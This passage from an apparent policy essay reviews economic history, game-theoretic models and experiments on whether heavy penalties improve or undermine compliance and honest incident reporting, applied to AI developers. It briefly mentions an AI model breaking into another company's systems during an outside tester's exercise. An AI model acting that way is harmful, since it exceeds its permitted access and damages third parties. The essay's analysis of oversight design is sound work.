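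Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes effort-intensive work, such as hauling ore, where output depends mostly on exertion, from care-intensive work, such as tending vines, where it depends mostly on attention. Every job needs some of each. The threat of pain makes people anxious, and anxious people can haul more ore, but they get careless and prune vines badly. Masters in care-intensive trades therefore did better with ordinary rewards, including the prospect of freedom.

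Fenoaltea's psychological argument rests partly on an estimate that at most a quarter of soldiers who come under attack ever shoot back, which military historians have since challenged. His evidence from mines is better. In the silver mines of Potosí, in the Andes, forced labourers carried and ground the ore while free men did the skilled work of cutting it from the seam. On galleys, the best arrangement of oars needed trained rowers, so fleets sometimes used free crews instead of slaves.

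Careless or resentful workers can also damage what they work with. Fenoaltea estimates that in the American South around 1860, the buildings, animals, tools and other assets they could damage were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, he estimates that the vines and other improvements were worth roughly the full price of a slave, even allowing for four dependants per worker, so the owner had about four times as much to lose relative to that price.

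Fenoaltea explains some exceptions less convincingly. In the Chocó region of Colombia, masters often freed slave miners, although mining is supposed to be effort-intensive. Fenoaltea replies that these miners worked surface deposits, which took more care than effort to mine. He may be right, but his theory is hard to refute if he can reclassify a job after seeing how masters treated the workers.

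### What the master can see

Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and information*, reaches similar predictions without relying on the psychology of fear. A landowner can count the baskets a picker fills, but if a slave runs a shop in another port and loses money, the owner can't easily tell whether the man was idle or trade was bad. The threat then has to be larger to have any effect, and the owner more often punishes people who did as they were told.

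A simple example with invented numbers shows how quickly the punishment must grow as the master's judgment becomes less accurate. Suppose the slave finds hard work as bad as losing $10, and the master punishes whenever he thinks he sees idleness. If he judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, idling raises the chance of punishment from 5 to 95 per cent, so a punishment as bad as losing about $11 keeps the slave at work. A diligent slave is still punished one time in twenty, for an average loss of $0.56. If the master judges correctly only 60 per cent of the time, idling raises the chance of punishment only from 40 to 60 per cent, so the punishment must be as bad as losing $50. The diligent slave is then punished two times in five, for an average loss of $20.

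A reward must be as large as a punishment to have the same effect, and the master pays it whenever he thinks he sees diligence. That costs him about $10.56 on average when he can judge well and $30 when he can't. Threats would be cheaper in both cases if beatings didn't reduce the worker's output. But if every dollar's worth of pain costs the master two dollars in lost work, because the injured man took years to train, punishment costs him about $1.11 when he can judge well and $40 when he can't. He will therefore beat the picker, whose diligence he can judge well, and reward the shopkeeper, whose diligence he can't.

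Roman masters usually relied on physical punishment for simple manual work and often used rewards for work that needed thought and initiative. *Slavery and Freedom*, an earlier version of the argument by Dari-Mattiacci, describes freed slaves who became richer than senators. From the third century BC, Roman magistrates developed legal remedies that let outsiders enforce a slave's contracts against his master. Masters could then run businesses through slaves, who each managed a fund that legally remained the master's. *Slavery and information* compares Rome with Atlantic slave societies and finds that in both, slaves had better chances of freedom if they did jobs that masters could not easily monitor.

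This evidence does not cleanly separate Dari-Mattiacci's explanation from Fenoaltea's. A slave who managed a warehouse did careful work, knew things his master didn't, and had cost a lot to buy or train, so both theories predict that he would be rewarded. Dari-Mattiacci's best argument is that information also explains why rewards varied so much in size and why masters of skilled slaves kept using punishment alongside them. The Romans also kept using terror. A decree of AD 10 ordered the torture of every slave living in a murdered master's house, and death for any who could not prove they had done all they could to save him.

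A regulator has less reason than a slave-owner to prefer rewards, because a fine doesn't injure anything the regulator owns. But errors still expose good-faith reporters to the penalty, and the penalty has to be larger when their reports are harder to judge.

### A model in which coercion raises effort

Threats look more effective in formal models of forced labour. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, shows that an employer may rationally threaten pain, and that the pain falls on people with bad alternatives. He uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat children and not adults.

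Suppose a task succeeds 80 per cent of the time if a worker tries hard, and she tries hard only if success leaves her $10 better off than failure. The effort is as bad for her as losing $3. An employer who pays $10 for success and nothing for failure gives her $8 on average, or $5 after subtracting $3 for her effort. If her next-best job is worth $5 to her, she accepts. If that job is worth only $1, the employer can pay $6 for success and inflict pain as bad as losing $4 for failure. The gap is still $10, so she works as hard as before, but she is left with the equivalent of $1 on average after subtracting her effort.

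Chwe's employer takes the worker's alternatives as he finds them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, let the employer make them worse. They call the means of doing so "guns", which covers armed guards but also confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. The model runs in four steps:

1. The employer chooses an amount of guns, *g*, at a cost of ηχ(*g*), where η reflects how expensive the law and technology make coercion. Each additional gun costs more than the last.
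2. He offers a contract that sets a wage and a punishment for success and for failure.
3. The worker accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she gets *ū* − *g*, the value of her outside option less the harm the employer can do her as she leaves.
4. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, *a*, which is also the probability of success, at a personal cost of *c*(*a*).

The employer cannot pay her less than nothing, and he has to leave her at least as well off as she would be if she refused. Once he has chosen the cheapest contract that gets effort *a*, his profit is

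Pxa − a[(1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g] − ηχ(g)

where *x* is the output from a success and *P* its price. The square bracket contains the wage for success, and *c*′(*a*) is the gap she needs between success and failure. In the example above, a worker with a $5 alternative who faces $4 worth of guns gets a wage of 0.2 × 10 + 3 + 5 − 4 = $6. The guns have turned her into the worker whose alternative was worth only $1.

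Every extra dollar of *g* lowers that wage by a dollar, but the employer saves it only when the worker succeeds. If she succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the extra dollar saves him 80 cents on average, and if she succeeds 40 per cent of the time, 40 cents. The best choice of *g* therefore satisfies χ′(*g*) = *a*/η, so an employer who wants more effort also uses more coercion. Using more coercion also leads him to want more effort, because it makes a hard-working employee cheaper. Effort rises when coercion gets cheaper, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky connect with Fogel and Engerman's (1974) finding that slaves in the American South were highly productive.

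This result is a serious problem for the claim that punishment always makes people work worse. "Effort" in the model is whatever raises the chance of success, which need not be physical work, so the result should also apply to designers if the employer can recognise a good design. The model does not justify coercion. Coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker in the model, and it can push effort above the efficient level.

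In the model, an employer uses less coercion on a worker who has better prospects elsewhere, though one might expect him to need more to keep her. Good prospects make a hard-working employee expensive, so he settles for less effort from her. She then succeeds less often, and coercion saves him less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to interpret the decline of serfdom in Western Europe after the Black Death, when scarce workers could find better terms elsewhere, particularly in the cities. In Eastern Europe, where cities were weaker and Western buyers wanted grain, coercion increased as the population fell.

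Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another possible explanation for Fenoaltea's pattern, based on which skills workers choose to learn. Suppose that before the employer decides how much coercion to use, a worker can learn either his particular machinery or a trade that she could practise anywhere. If she learns the machinery, she becomes more productive in this job and the employer coerces her more, whereas learning the trade improves her alternatives and leads him to coerce her less. Coerced workers therefore learn too little about their current job, and may even have an incentive to sabotage their employer's equipment. This could explain why slavery was rarer in care-intensive work, provided that such work depends heavily on job-specific knowledge.

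The model has limited implications for monitoring obligations for two reasons. First, the employer can see whether the work succeeded, whereas an authority that waits for reports depends on the firm to tell it. Second, a fine for failing to report is more like the contract's punishment for failure than like guns. The closest regulatory equivalent to guns is anything that makes it costly for a firm to leave, such as the loss of a large market.

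### Work that the penalty does not measure

The worker in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model also has only one task. In most skilled jobs, a superior can measure some tasks but not others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that a strong incentive on a measurable task can then do harm, because the worker spends more time on it and less on everything else. A flat wage may be better even when good measures exist for part of the job. They write about pay, but the reasoning applies equally to penalties.

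Suppose a safety engineer divides a 40-hour week between logging incidents on time, which the regulator can check, and finding out what caused them, which it can't. Left alone, she logs for 10 hours and investigates for 30. She dislikes departing from this split, and moving one more hour to logging is as bad for her as losing $4 for every hour she has already moved. If each hour of logging cuts the penalty she expects by *f* dollars, she moves *f*/4 hours. For simplicity, let the value of her work be the hours of logging multiplied by the hours of investigation, since each is of little use without the other.

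| Penalty avoided per hour of logging, f | Hours logging | Hours investigating | Value of her work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| $20 | 15 | 25 | 375 |
| $40 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $80 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $100 | 35 | 5 | 175 |

A moderate penalty improves her work because she was logging too little. Above $40, every increase makes her work worse overall, although the part the regulator can see keeps improving. The turning point depends on how she would have spent her time without the penalty. For an engineer who already logged for 20 hours, any penalty would reduce the value of her work.

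Holmström and Milgrom advise separating the tasks, which here would mean giving the logging to a clerk. That helps if the clerk doesn't need the engineer's expertise, but in a complicated system the engineer may be the only person who understands an incident well enough to describe it.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

Rulers who want nuclear weapons depend heavily on people whose work they don't understand. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans asks why so many of these rulers have failed, even though nuclear hardware and knowledge have spread around the world. At least half of the weapons projects begun since 1970 have definitively failed, and the successful ones have generally taken far longer than expected. His explanation is that rulers in developing countries unintentionally thwart their own plans by undermining the professionalism of their scientific and technical staff.

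One of Hymans's cases is Yugoslavia, where Tito started a nuclear programme in the 1940s that was badly organised and lost scientists to the West. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Tito ordered his generals to produce one too, and they failed, according to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Hymans contrasts this with China. Mao pushed just as hard for a bomb, but Nie Rongzhen, who organised the project, was free to draw on his staff's nationalism and professional pride. China tested a device after about five years. Mao's government persecuted intellectuals on a large scale in these years, so a brutal state can evidently build a bomb if somebody protects the people working on it.

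The contrast is suggestive, but the cases differed in other ways too. In the interview *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (Keck, 2012), Hymans acknowledged the international controls and inspections meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. These barely existed when the first nuclear powers built theirs. States with weak institutions are also likely both to bully their scientists and to run short of money and technicians, so their projects could fail more often even if the bullying did no harm. Much of what Hymans criticises is political meddling, which need not involve punishment.

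Giving experts autonomy does not guarantee reliable results either. In Argentina around 1950, Juan Perón gave an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, an island laboratory and a generous budget. Perón did not interfere with the work and had no way of checking it. In 1951 he announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Argentine scientists who eventually inspected the work found nothing to support the claim.

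### The Soviet prison design bureaux

*Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success* (2024), a University of Louisville news report, gives Hymans's thesis in its strongest form, that only countries which let scientists work without political pressure have built successful nuclear programmes. This is hard to reconcile with the Soviet project, which tested a bomb in 1949 under the supervision of Lavrenty Beria, a former head of the secret police.

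Soviet aviation is an even starker case. In the late 1930s the secret police arrested many of the country's aircraft designers, then put them back to work in prison bureaux that the inmates called *sharashki*. Andrei Tupolev, perhaps the most eminent of them, led a team of prisoners that designed the Tu-2 bomber. Another team of prisoners, under Vladimir Petlyakov, designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space effort, survived a labour camp and then worked under Tupolev as a prisoner.

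So frightened people can do difficult design work, at least under the conditions that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe. A prisoner who refused risked going back to the camps, so his outside option was extremely bad. His overseers did not need to understand aerodynamics to judge the result, because they could see how a bomber performed in test flights. They also used rewards. Prisoners in the bureaux ate far better than those in the camps, and successful designers could win their freedom, as Petlyakov did in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941.

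It is much harder to say whether coercion improved the designs. Tupolev was a leading designer before his arrest and remained one after his release, and nobody knows what aircraft he would have built as a free man in the years between. During the terror, the secret police also killed talented people, including the aircraft designer Konstantin Kalinin, whom they shot in 1938.

The bureaux are also poor evidence of how threats affect disclosure. Prosecutors had accused many of these engineers of sabotage. If one of them found a mistake in his own wing design, he had good reason to fix it quietly rather than record it for the secret police. The same threat could therefore lead engineers to build a good aircraft without keeping a full record of its faults.

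Cases like these are most useful against sweeping claims. A single successful bomber shows that coerced people can design, and Richter's failure shows that autonomy isn't sufficient. But these cases can't show how often threats help or by how much, because people write about the famous aircraft and forget the prison projects that failed. To measure the effect, a researcher would need a full list of projects, with each ruler's methods rated by someone who didn't know how the project had ended.

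### Iraq under inspection

The UN inspections of Iraq come closer to a monitoring obligation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in force in the meantime. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without inspectors present or adequate records. Until 1995 it denied having developed biological weapons, and it handed over a mass of documents only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons programmes, defected. By 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles left but could not convince its opponents of this, and a US-led coalition invaded.

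Iraq had thus largely met its duty to disarm but failed in its duty to report. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, attributes the distorted disclosures to officials' fear of punishment by both their own superiors and the foreign powers behind the inspections. A document that supported the country's case could still incriminate the person who had kept it. Similarly, an engineer at a company may fear her manager more than the regulator, and a larger fine on the company may increase that fear.

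Iraq's earlier lies also changed the choice it faced. In the firm's reporting decision, a firm that reports on time pays only R, the cost of disclosure. A firm that has already filed a false report has to admit to that too, so telling the truth costs it R + N, where N is the penalty for silence. Continued silence costs p(R + N), which is always less unless discovery is certain, so no penalty, however large, will get the truth out of this firm. Suppose instead that the authority charges late confessors only a fraction *d* of the penalty. They come forward if

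R + dN ≤ p(R + N),

which a larger penalty can bring about only if *d* is smaller than the detection probability, p. With R at $20m and p at one half, a firm that would pay a quarter of the penalty confesses once N reaches $40m. If it would have to pay 60 per cent, it never confesses, and each increase in N makes confession less attractive. Here a heavier penalty for silence does discourage the truth, but only among those who have already lied.

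Iraq had little reason to expect that confessing would bring relief from sanctions. In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the view that compliance on weapons should be enough to end them. A state that must let a rival inspect its computing power might face the same choice between confessing and continuing to conceal if it had previously understated its holdings. Late confession should be easier for companies, because they have less to lose than Saddam's government did and courts are more predictable than the Security Council. But a developer that described an incident as minor in its first report, and learned a month later that it wasn't, would still have some of the same reasons not to correct the report.

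### Checking, information and the freedom to leave

Coercion produced good work from skilled people mainly when others could check the result without taking their word for it. Some incident reports can be checked this way. If an AI model breaks into another company's systems, that company's own logs may confirm or contradict the developer's account. A report that a developer tested its model thoroughly and found nothing alarming is more like the accounts of the distant shop. The authority can check that the tests took place far more easily than it can check whether they were any good, so a heavy penalty will produce more of the testing that the authority can count.

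Access to the underlying records can move a report from the hard category to the easy one, but only if the authority employs people who understand them. Perón had every legal right to inspect Richter's laboratory, but until late in the affair he lacked the judgement of physicists who didn't work for Richter. If only the regulated company's staff can interpret the evidence, the authority needs their cooperation as well as their files, and threatening them over honest mistakes is a poor way to get it.

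Engineers may be able to leave an AI company more easily than the company can leave a large market. *Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira, 2021) identifies the slave's inability to quit and the use of physical punishment as the two advantages that slaves offered over hired workers. An AI company can neither stop its engineers from quitting nor physically punish them. If it responds to a new penalty by blaming whoever reports a fault, the engineers with the best prospects elsewhere can go, as Yugoslavia's scientists did. Those who stay have reason to build skills that other employers want instead of learning the weaknesses of the company's own systems. The company may find it much harder to leave a country whose customers it needs. A government with a large market can therefore impose duties that a small one can't, but the engineers who must find and describe the incidents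 remain free to work elsewhere.

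## Controlled experiments on fines, control and cooperation

The record of coerced work can't show what the same people would have done without the threat. Experimenters can get closer by randomly choosing who faces a penalty and comparing them with those who don't. Few of these experiments involve a duty to report, and most use students playing for small sums. But they can show whether crowding out happens, and whether small or large penalties cause it.

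### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. They dropped it twelve weeks later. The other four never had a fine.

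| Average late collections per centre per week | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | Whole period of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres dropped it. Hiding cannot explain this, because the teachers saw every late parent.

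Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations, one based on information and the other on social norms. In the first, the contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would eventually expel the child. Parents inferred from the fine that the worst that could happen was paying 10 shekels, and removing it did not restore that fear. In the second, parents had treated the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The service was cheap, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

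Only the second explanation, based on norms, is crowding out. The first, based on information, works just as well for entirely selfish parents, and it more easily explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that with norms, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, that something once sold remains a commodity even when its price drops to zero. They say their data can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to a legislature because, if the information explanation is right, a modest penalty backfires only where firms had previously feared something worse.

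Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention American centres that charge larger fines, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents, though they did not measure this. A French city that began fining late parents at its municipal centres did not get the rise in lateness seen in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme, explained it by the burden on staff, scaled the fine to the delay and the family's income, and kept expulsion as a last resort. Because the two schemes differed in so many ways, we cannot tell which difference mattered. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, takes up the Haifa study for replication.

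### Weak sanctions and business decisions

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, used a setting closer to regulation. Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose firms had agreed to limit their emissions. In two studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of inspections and fines than under no system. The second study suggested that this was because people tended to see the choice as a business decision when sanctions were in place, and were more likely to see it as an ethical one when there were none.

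Managers who see the decision as an ethical one ask whether it would be wrong to break the agreement, while those who see it as a business decision ask how much they would lose by breaking it. Under a weak sanction, they would lose very little. The same reasoning implies that a strong sanction could restore cooperation, because managers who are already calculating will respond to a large enough penalty. As sanctions got stronger, compliance would first fall and then recover, as on Braithwaite's curve, but without anyone feeling defiant.

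Small rewards can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid students 60 shekels to take part and asked them 50 questions from an IQ test. Some students could earn an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, and others heard nothing about extra money. The students offered 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including those offered nothing extra. This supports the idea that a trivial sum of money can replace a better motive, although the students faced no penalty and had no moral duty to do well.

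### Threats between people who could trust each other

In a trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. A purely selfish trustee returns nothing. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) let some investors say how much they wanted back and threaten to fine a trustee who returned less. If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. Demanding 15 back would split the 30 evenly, while demanding 25 would leave the trustee only 5. Threats that revealed greed destroyed altruistic cooperation almost completely, while threats that trustees saw as fair left it intact. The fine was the same size in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

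Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, ran a similar game with chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry and with students. The executives trusted more and were more trustworthy than the students, but explicit threats made both groups less trustworthy. Trustees were most trustworthy when the investor could have threatened them but chose not to, and least trustworthy when the investor did threaten them. Most investors still made the threat, though executives did so significantly less often than students.

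This is some of the best experimental support for Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to keep severe penalties in reserve. It also shows that business people don't necessarily treat a threat as just another business cost. But the investor in these games chooses whether to threaten a particular person, and the trustee can take that choice as a sign of distrust or greed. A statute threatens every company equally, so it doesn't single out any one of them in this way. The result therefore probably applies better to an inspector who decides whether to prosecute than to a legislature that sets the maximum fine.

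Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied control without fines. In their experiment, an agent had 120 units and decided how many to give to a principal, who received two units for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either impose a small minimum or leave the agent free to choose. Many agents gave less when the principal had imposed a minimum, and overall the principals who did so lost more than they gained. A firm might similarly respond to a disclosure rule by cutting a generous voluntary report down to what the rule requires.

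Later studies have weakened that result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10 units. They again found that control had hidden costs, but called their study an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, then ran four repetitions with 476 students. The hidden costs appeared again, but they were usually too small to undermine the incentive significantly. FORRT, a network that promotes open research, lists the outcome as mixed in its replication atlas (*The Hidden Costs of Control*). Some people do resent control, but their resentment doesn't necessarily outweigh what control achieves.

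### Public goods and tax returns

Punishment increases cooperation in the experiments of Fehr and Gächter (2000), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 to every player, so it returns 1.6 to the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32, but any one of them would earn more by keeping his tokens while the others contribute. Without punishment, contributions begin at around half of the tokens and decline over time. When players can see what the others gave and can pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings, contributions rise, and in groups that stay together they approach the maximum.

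Other members of the group impose the punishment on people whom everyone can see free-riding, and they lose money by doing so, which gives the target little reason to suspect greed. An authority that enforces a reporting duty lacks both advantages, because it doesn't share in the loss and often can't see who is holding back.

Laboratory tax games are closer to a reporting duty, since a tax return is a report about oneself. Participants receive an income, choose how much of it to declare, and pay tax on that amount. Random audits catch some of those who under-declare, who then pay a fine. The tax represents the cost of disclosure, the fine represents the penalty for withholding information, and the audit rate represents the probability of detection. In an early game with a small group of Israeli students, Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg (1978) found that large fines deterred evasion better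 than frequent audits. Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992) found that people declared more when either fines or audit rates rose, but only modestly. Neither result suggests that heavier fines make people declare less.

### Cartels, fines and leniency

The most relevant experiments are about price-fixing. Members of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree on prices, know something the authority doesn't and must decide whether to report it. Many countries offer *leniency*, which spares the first member to report from punishment. Leniency is a kind of *safe harbour*, a rule that reduces or removes punishment for those who report promptly and correct the fault.

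In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play firms that competed in pairs. In each round, each player chose a price from 0 to 12. If both chose 3, the competitive price, each earned 100 points. If both chose 9, each earned 180. But if one chose 9 and the other undercut to 7, the player who undercut earned 296 and the other earned 20. Before choosing, the two could agree to discuss prices, which made them a cartel.

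In one treatment this was legal. In the other three, an authority had a 10 per cent chance per round of catching an unreported cartel, and it then fined both members 200 points. Members could also report the cartel themselves, either secretly as they set their price or openly after seeing the partner's price. Any report led to a certain conviction, and the treatments differed in what happened to the reporter:

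- With fines alone, the reporter paid the full 200 points, and so did the partner.
- With leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing, and the partner paid 200. If both reported, each paid 100.
- With rewards, a member who reported alone also received the partner's fine.

| | No law | Fines alone | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel, average per round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
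| Chance that a member reports the cartel, per round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price within cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines alone clearly reduced the number of cartels but didn't lower prices. The average price rose, though only with weak statistical significance. Judging the law by the number of cartels would therefore have made it look successful, even though customers would have paid no less than before.

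The main reason seems to be that players used the fine to punish partners who cheated. A player whose partner had undercut the agreed price could report the cartel, and both then paid 200 points. Players did this in 29 per cent of such cases, which gave cartel members more reason to keep to the agreement. To check this explanation, Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, and the average price within cartels in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. They also ran a version in which nobody met the same partner twice, so revenge could not improve anyone's future earnings. Players took revenge at least as often, which suggests they acted more from anger than strategy. Bigoni and colleagues doubt that this kind of punishment matters much in real cartels, which usually have more members and face sanctions beyond the fine.

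Under leniency, about 70 per cent of those who undercut their partner now also secretly reported the cartel at the same moment, which protected them from the fine. Players betrayed in this way rarely formed another cartel with the same partner, whereas with fines alone close to 40 per cent of convicted cartels re-formed immediately. Overall, prices under leniency were lower than with fines alone but no lower than with no law, because the cartels that survived were stable and charged high prices. Only rewards clearly lowered prices. Of the 120 cartels formed under that treatment, 118 were reported in their first round, and many players had apparently joined only to collect the reward.

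Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) got a different result on prices. They also found fewer cartels under leniency, but the remaining ones charged less and broke up sooner. Their players stayed in the same groups throughout and couldn't report until prices were public, which may account for the difference. Dijkstra and Haan let participants talk freely, while most earlier experiments let them exchange only proposed prices. Free conversation helped them build trust and settle quarrels, so few cheated or reported. Executives can talk freely too, so leniency may produce fewer reports in real cartels than the experiment in Stockholm and Rome suggests.

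The effect on reporting itself is easier to interpret. Members caught without reporting faced a 200-point penalty both under fines alone and under leniency, but leniency cut the penalty for a sole reporter from 200 points to zero. The share of cartels that members reported rose more than fivefold. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting.

### A fine five times as large

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011), a second experiment from the same team, varied the size of the fine in the same pricing game, with 256 students in Rome. One version had a fine of 200 points and a 10 per cent chance of detection, and another had a fine of 1,000 and a 2 per cent chance. If nobody reported, the expected fine was 20 points per round in both. A third version kept the fine at 1,000 but removed detection by the authority, so the only risk of a fine came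 from a partner's report. The table shows how often players who weren't already in a cartel tried to form one.

| Fine | Chance of detection by the authority | Attempts without leniency | Attempts with leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 10% | 59% | 34% |
| 1,000 points | 2% | 38% | 25% |
| 1,000 points | 0% | 54% | 28% |

With no law, the rate was a little over three-quarters. The larger fine therefore deterred more cartels even when the expected fine stayed the same, with or without leniency. In Becker's model, the two combinations should have the same effect on risk-neutral people, and a fine that the authority never imposes should have no effect.

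Without leniency, the small fine was a weak deterrent partly because players could take revenge on a cheater by reporting the cartel and paying the fine themselves. A cheated player lost at most 160 points in a round, so paying 200 for revenge was conceivable, but paying 1,000 rarely was. When the experimenters kept the small fine but removed the option to report, attempts to form a cartel fell from 59 to 32 per cent.

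With leniency, a larger fine also makes it riskier to trust a partner, as the payoffs in the game show. Suppose two players agree on a price of 9, the authority never detects anything, and cheating ends cooperation for good. Each match has an 85 per cent chance of continuing after every round, so keeping the agreement with an honest partner is worth about 337 points more than undercutting to 7. If the partner cheats, however, keeping the agreement is 151 points worse than cheating too. Under leniency it is also worse by half the fine *F*, because the betrayed player pays all of it, while two players who betray each other pay half each. If *q* is the chance that the partner is honest, a player should keep the agreement only if

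337q ≥ (1 − q)(151 + F/2).

With a fine of 200 this requires *q* to be at least 43 per cent, and with a fine of 1,000 at least 66 per cent. Without leniency the fine falls equally on cheats and honest members, so 31 per cent is enough whatever the fine's size. This explains how a fine can deter people under leniency when the authority itself detects nothing, but not why attempts also fell without leniency. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that telling players that cartels were illegal may have deterred some of them.

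The larger fine did not clearly increase reporting, though. Under leniency, 41 of 71 players who undercut a partner reported secretly when the fine was 200. When it was 1,000, 7 of 13 did so if the authority had a 2 per cent chance of detection and 20 of 20 if it had none, but these last two groups are very small. Without leniency, betrayed players reported in about 12 of 61 cases under the small fine and 1 of 37 under the large fine with detection. The higher penalty reduced disclosure here, which is unsurprising because players who reported had to pay the fine themselves.

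When the fine was 1,000 but the authority never looked for collusion, average prices were also higher than the 4.3 charged with no law, at 5.2 without leniency and 4.7 with it. Fewer pairs colluded, but those that did charged high prices. The lowest average, 3.8, came from combining the large fine with leniency and a small chance of detection. These comparisons are tentative because each treatment had only one session, with 32 students who interacted repeatedly. A few unusually trusting or vengeful players could have influenced the whole group, and the statistics can't fully separate that influence from the effect of the fine.

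### Small penalties and unfair ones

The penalties that backfired in these experiments were mostly small. The Haifa fine was less than the cost of an hour of babysitting, and Tenbrunsel and Messick compared a weak sanction with none. The cartel game compared a small fine with a large one. Players used the small fine against each other, while the large one deterred more people. This is evidence against the simple claim that severity destroys compliance. It also gives some support to Braithwaite's curve, although no experiment here tested enough penalty levels to trace it.

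Perceived unfairness is a separate cause. Fehr and Rockenbach's trustees objected to greedy demands, not to the size of the fine. Nothing suggests that the Haifa parents thought 10 shekels unjust, and they may have come late because they found the fine reasonable. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to vary the size of a penalty independently of the fairness of the demand behind it. Until someone runs that experiment, very large penalties may still backfire because people think them unfair, even though moderately large ones work.

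The "large" fine was also modest in absolute terms. Its 1,000 points were worth €5 to the students, or about twelve times what a player gained from one round of successful collusion at the best price. Participants began with enough points to make bankruptcy unlikely, and none went bankrupt. These experiments did not test penalties that could close a company or end the career of the person who signs its reports.

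Leniency in the cartel experiments also depends on each player's fear that the other will report first. A developer faces that risk if it learned of an incident from an outside tester, as with the break-ins during Irregular's exercise, but not if it alone knows of the incident. A rule that protected whichever of the developer and the tester told the authorities first might have produced an early report, but it might also have made developers reluctant to let outsiders test their models.

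Companies differ from individual players in other ways. A company can be quicker to calculate than a student, because its lawyers estimate the penalty before anyone acts, or slower to report, because several managers have to agree to send bad news. Fehr and List's experiment with executives is a useful check on the first difference, but the executives played for themselves, with no board or legal department. Players in the cartel game couldn't pay to make detection less likely, move to a market where the law didn't apply, or choose not to know whether a cartel existed. The formal models predict that heavy penalties do the most damage through these responses, so we can learn little about them from the larger fine's good performance in the game.

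## Field studies of firms under tougher enforcement

Companies have options that the players in these experiments lacked. They can tamper with an instrument, move their pollution to a day when nobody is measuring, or claim to be too small for a duty to apply. To detect such responses, a researcher has to know both what a firm did and what it told the authority, and usually only the firm knows both. A few researchers have got around this by using satellite data, payroll records, and invoices that a firm's customers filed for their own reasons.

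### A stricter sulphur limit in China

In 2007 China's environment ministry began requiring large polluters to install instruments that continuously measure their chimney emissions. From the end of 2013, 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites. On 1 July 2014, a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide took effect for existing coal power plants. In less polluted regions the limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200. In "key regions", which were populous and heavily polluted, it fell to 50.

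Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' readings with measurements from a NASA satellite, which plant managers could not influence. They had data from 256 plants in four provinces but used only 35 for the satellite comparison, because a satellite picks up sulphur from every source in an area. These 35 were fairly isolated, each accounting for at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometres. They compared each plant's emissions before and after the deadline, allowing for the season, the weather over the plant, and year-to-year changes.

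| Change in sulphur dioxide after the deadline | Plants' own readings | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions (new limit 200) | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions (new limit 50) | −40% | no change |

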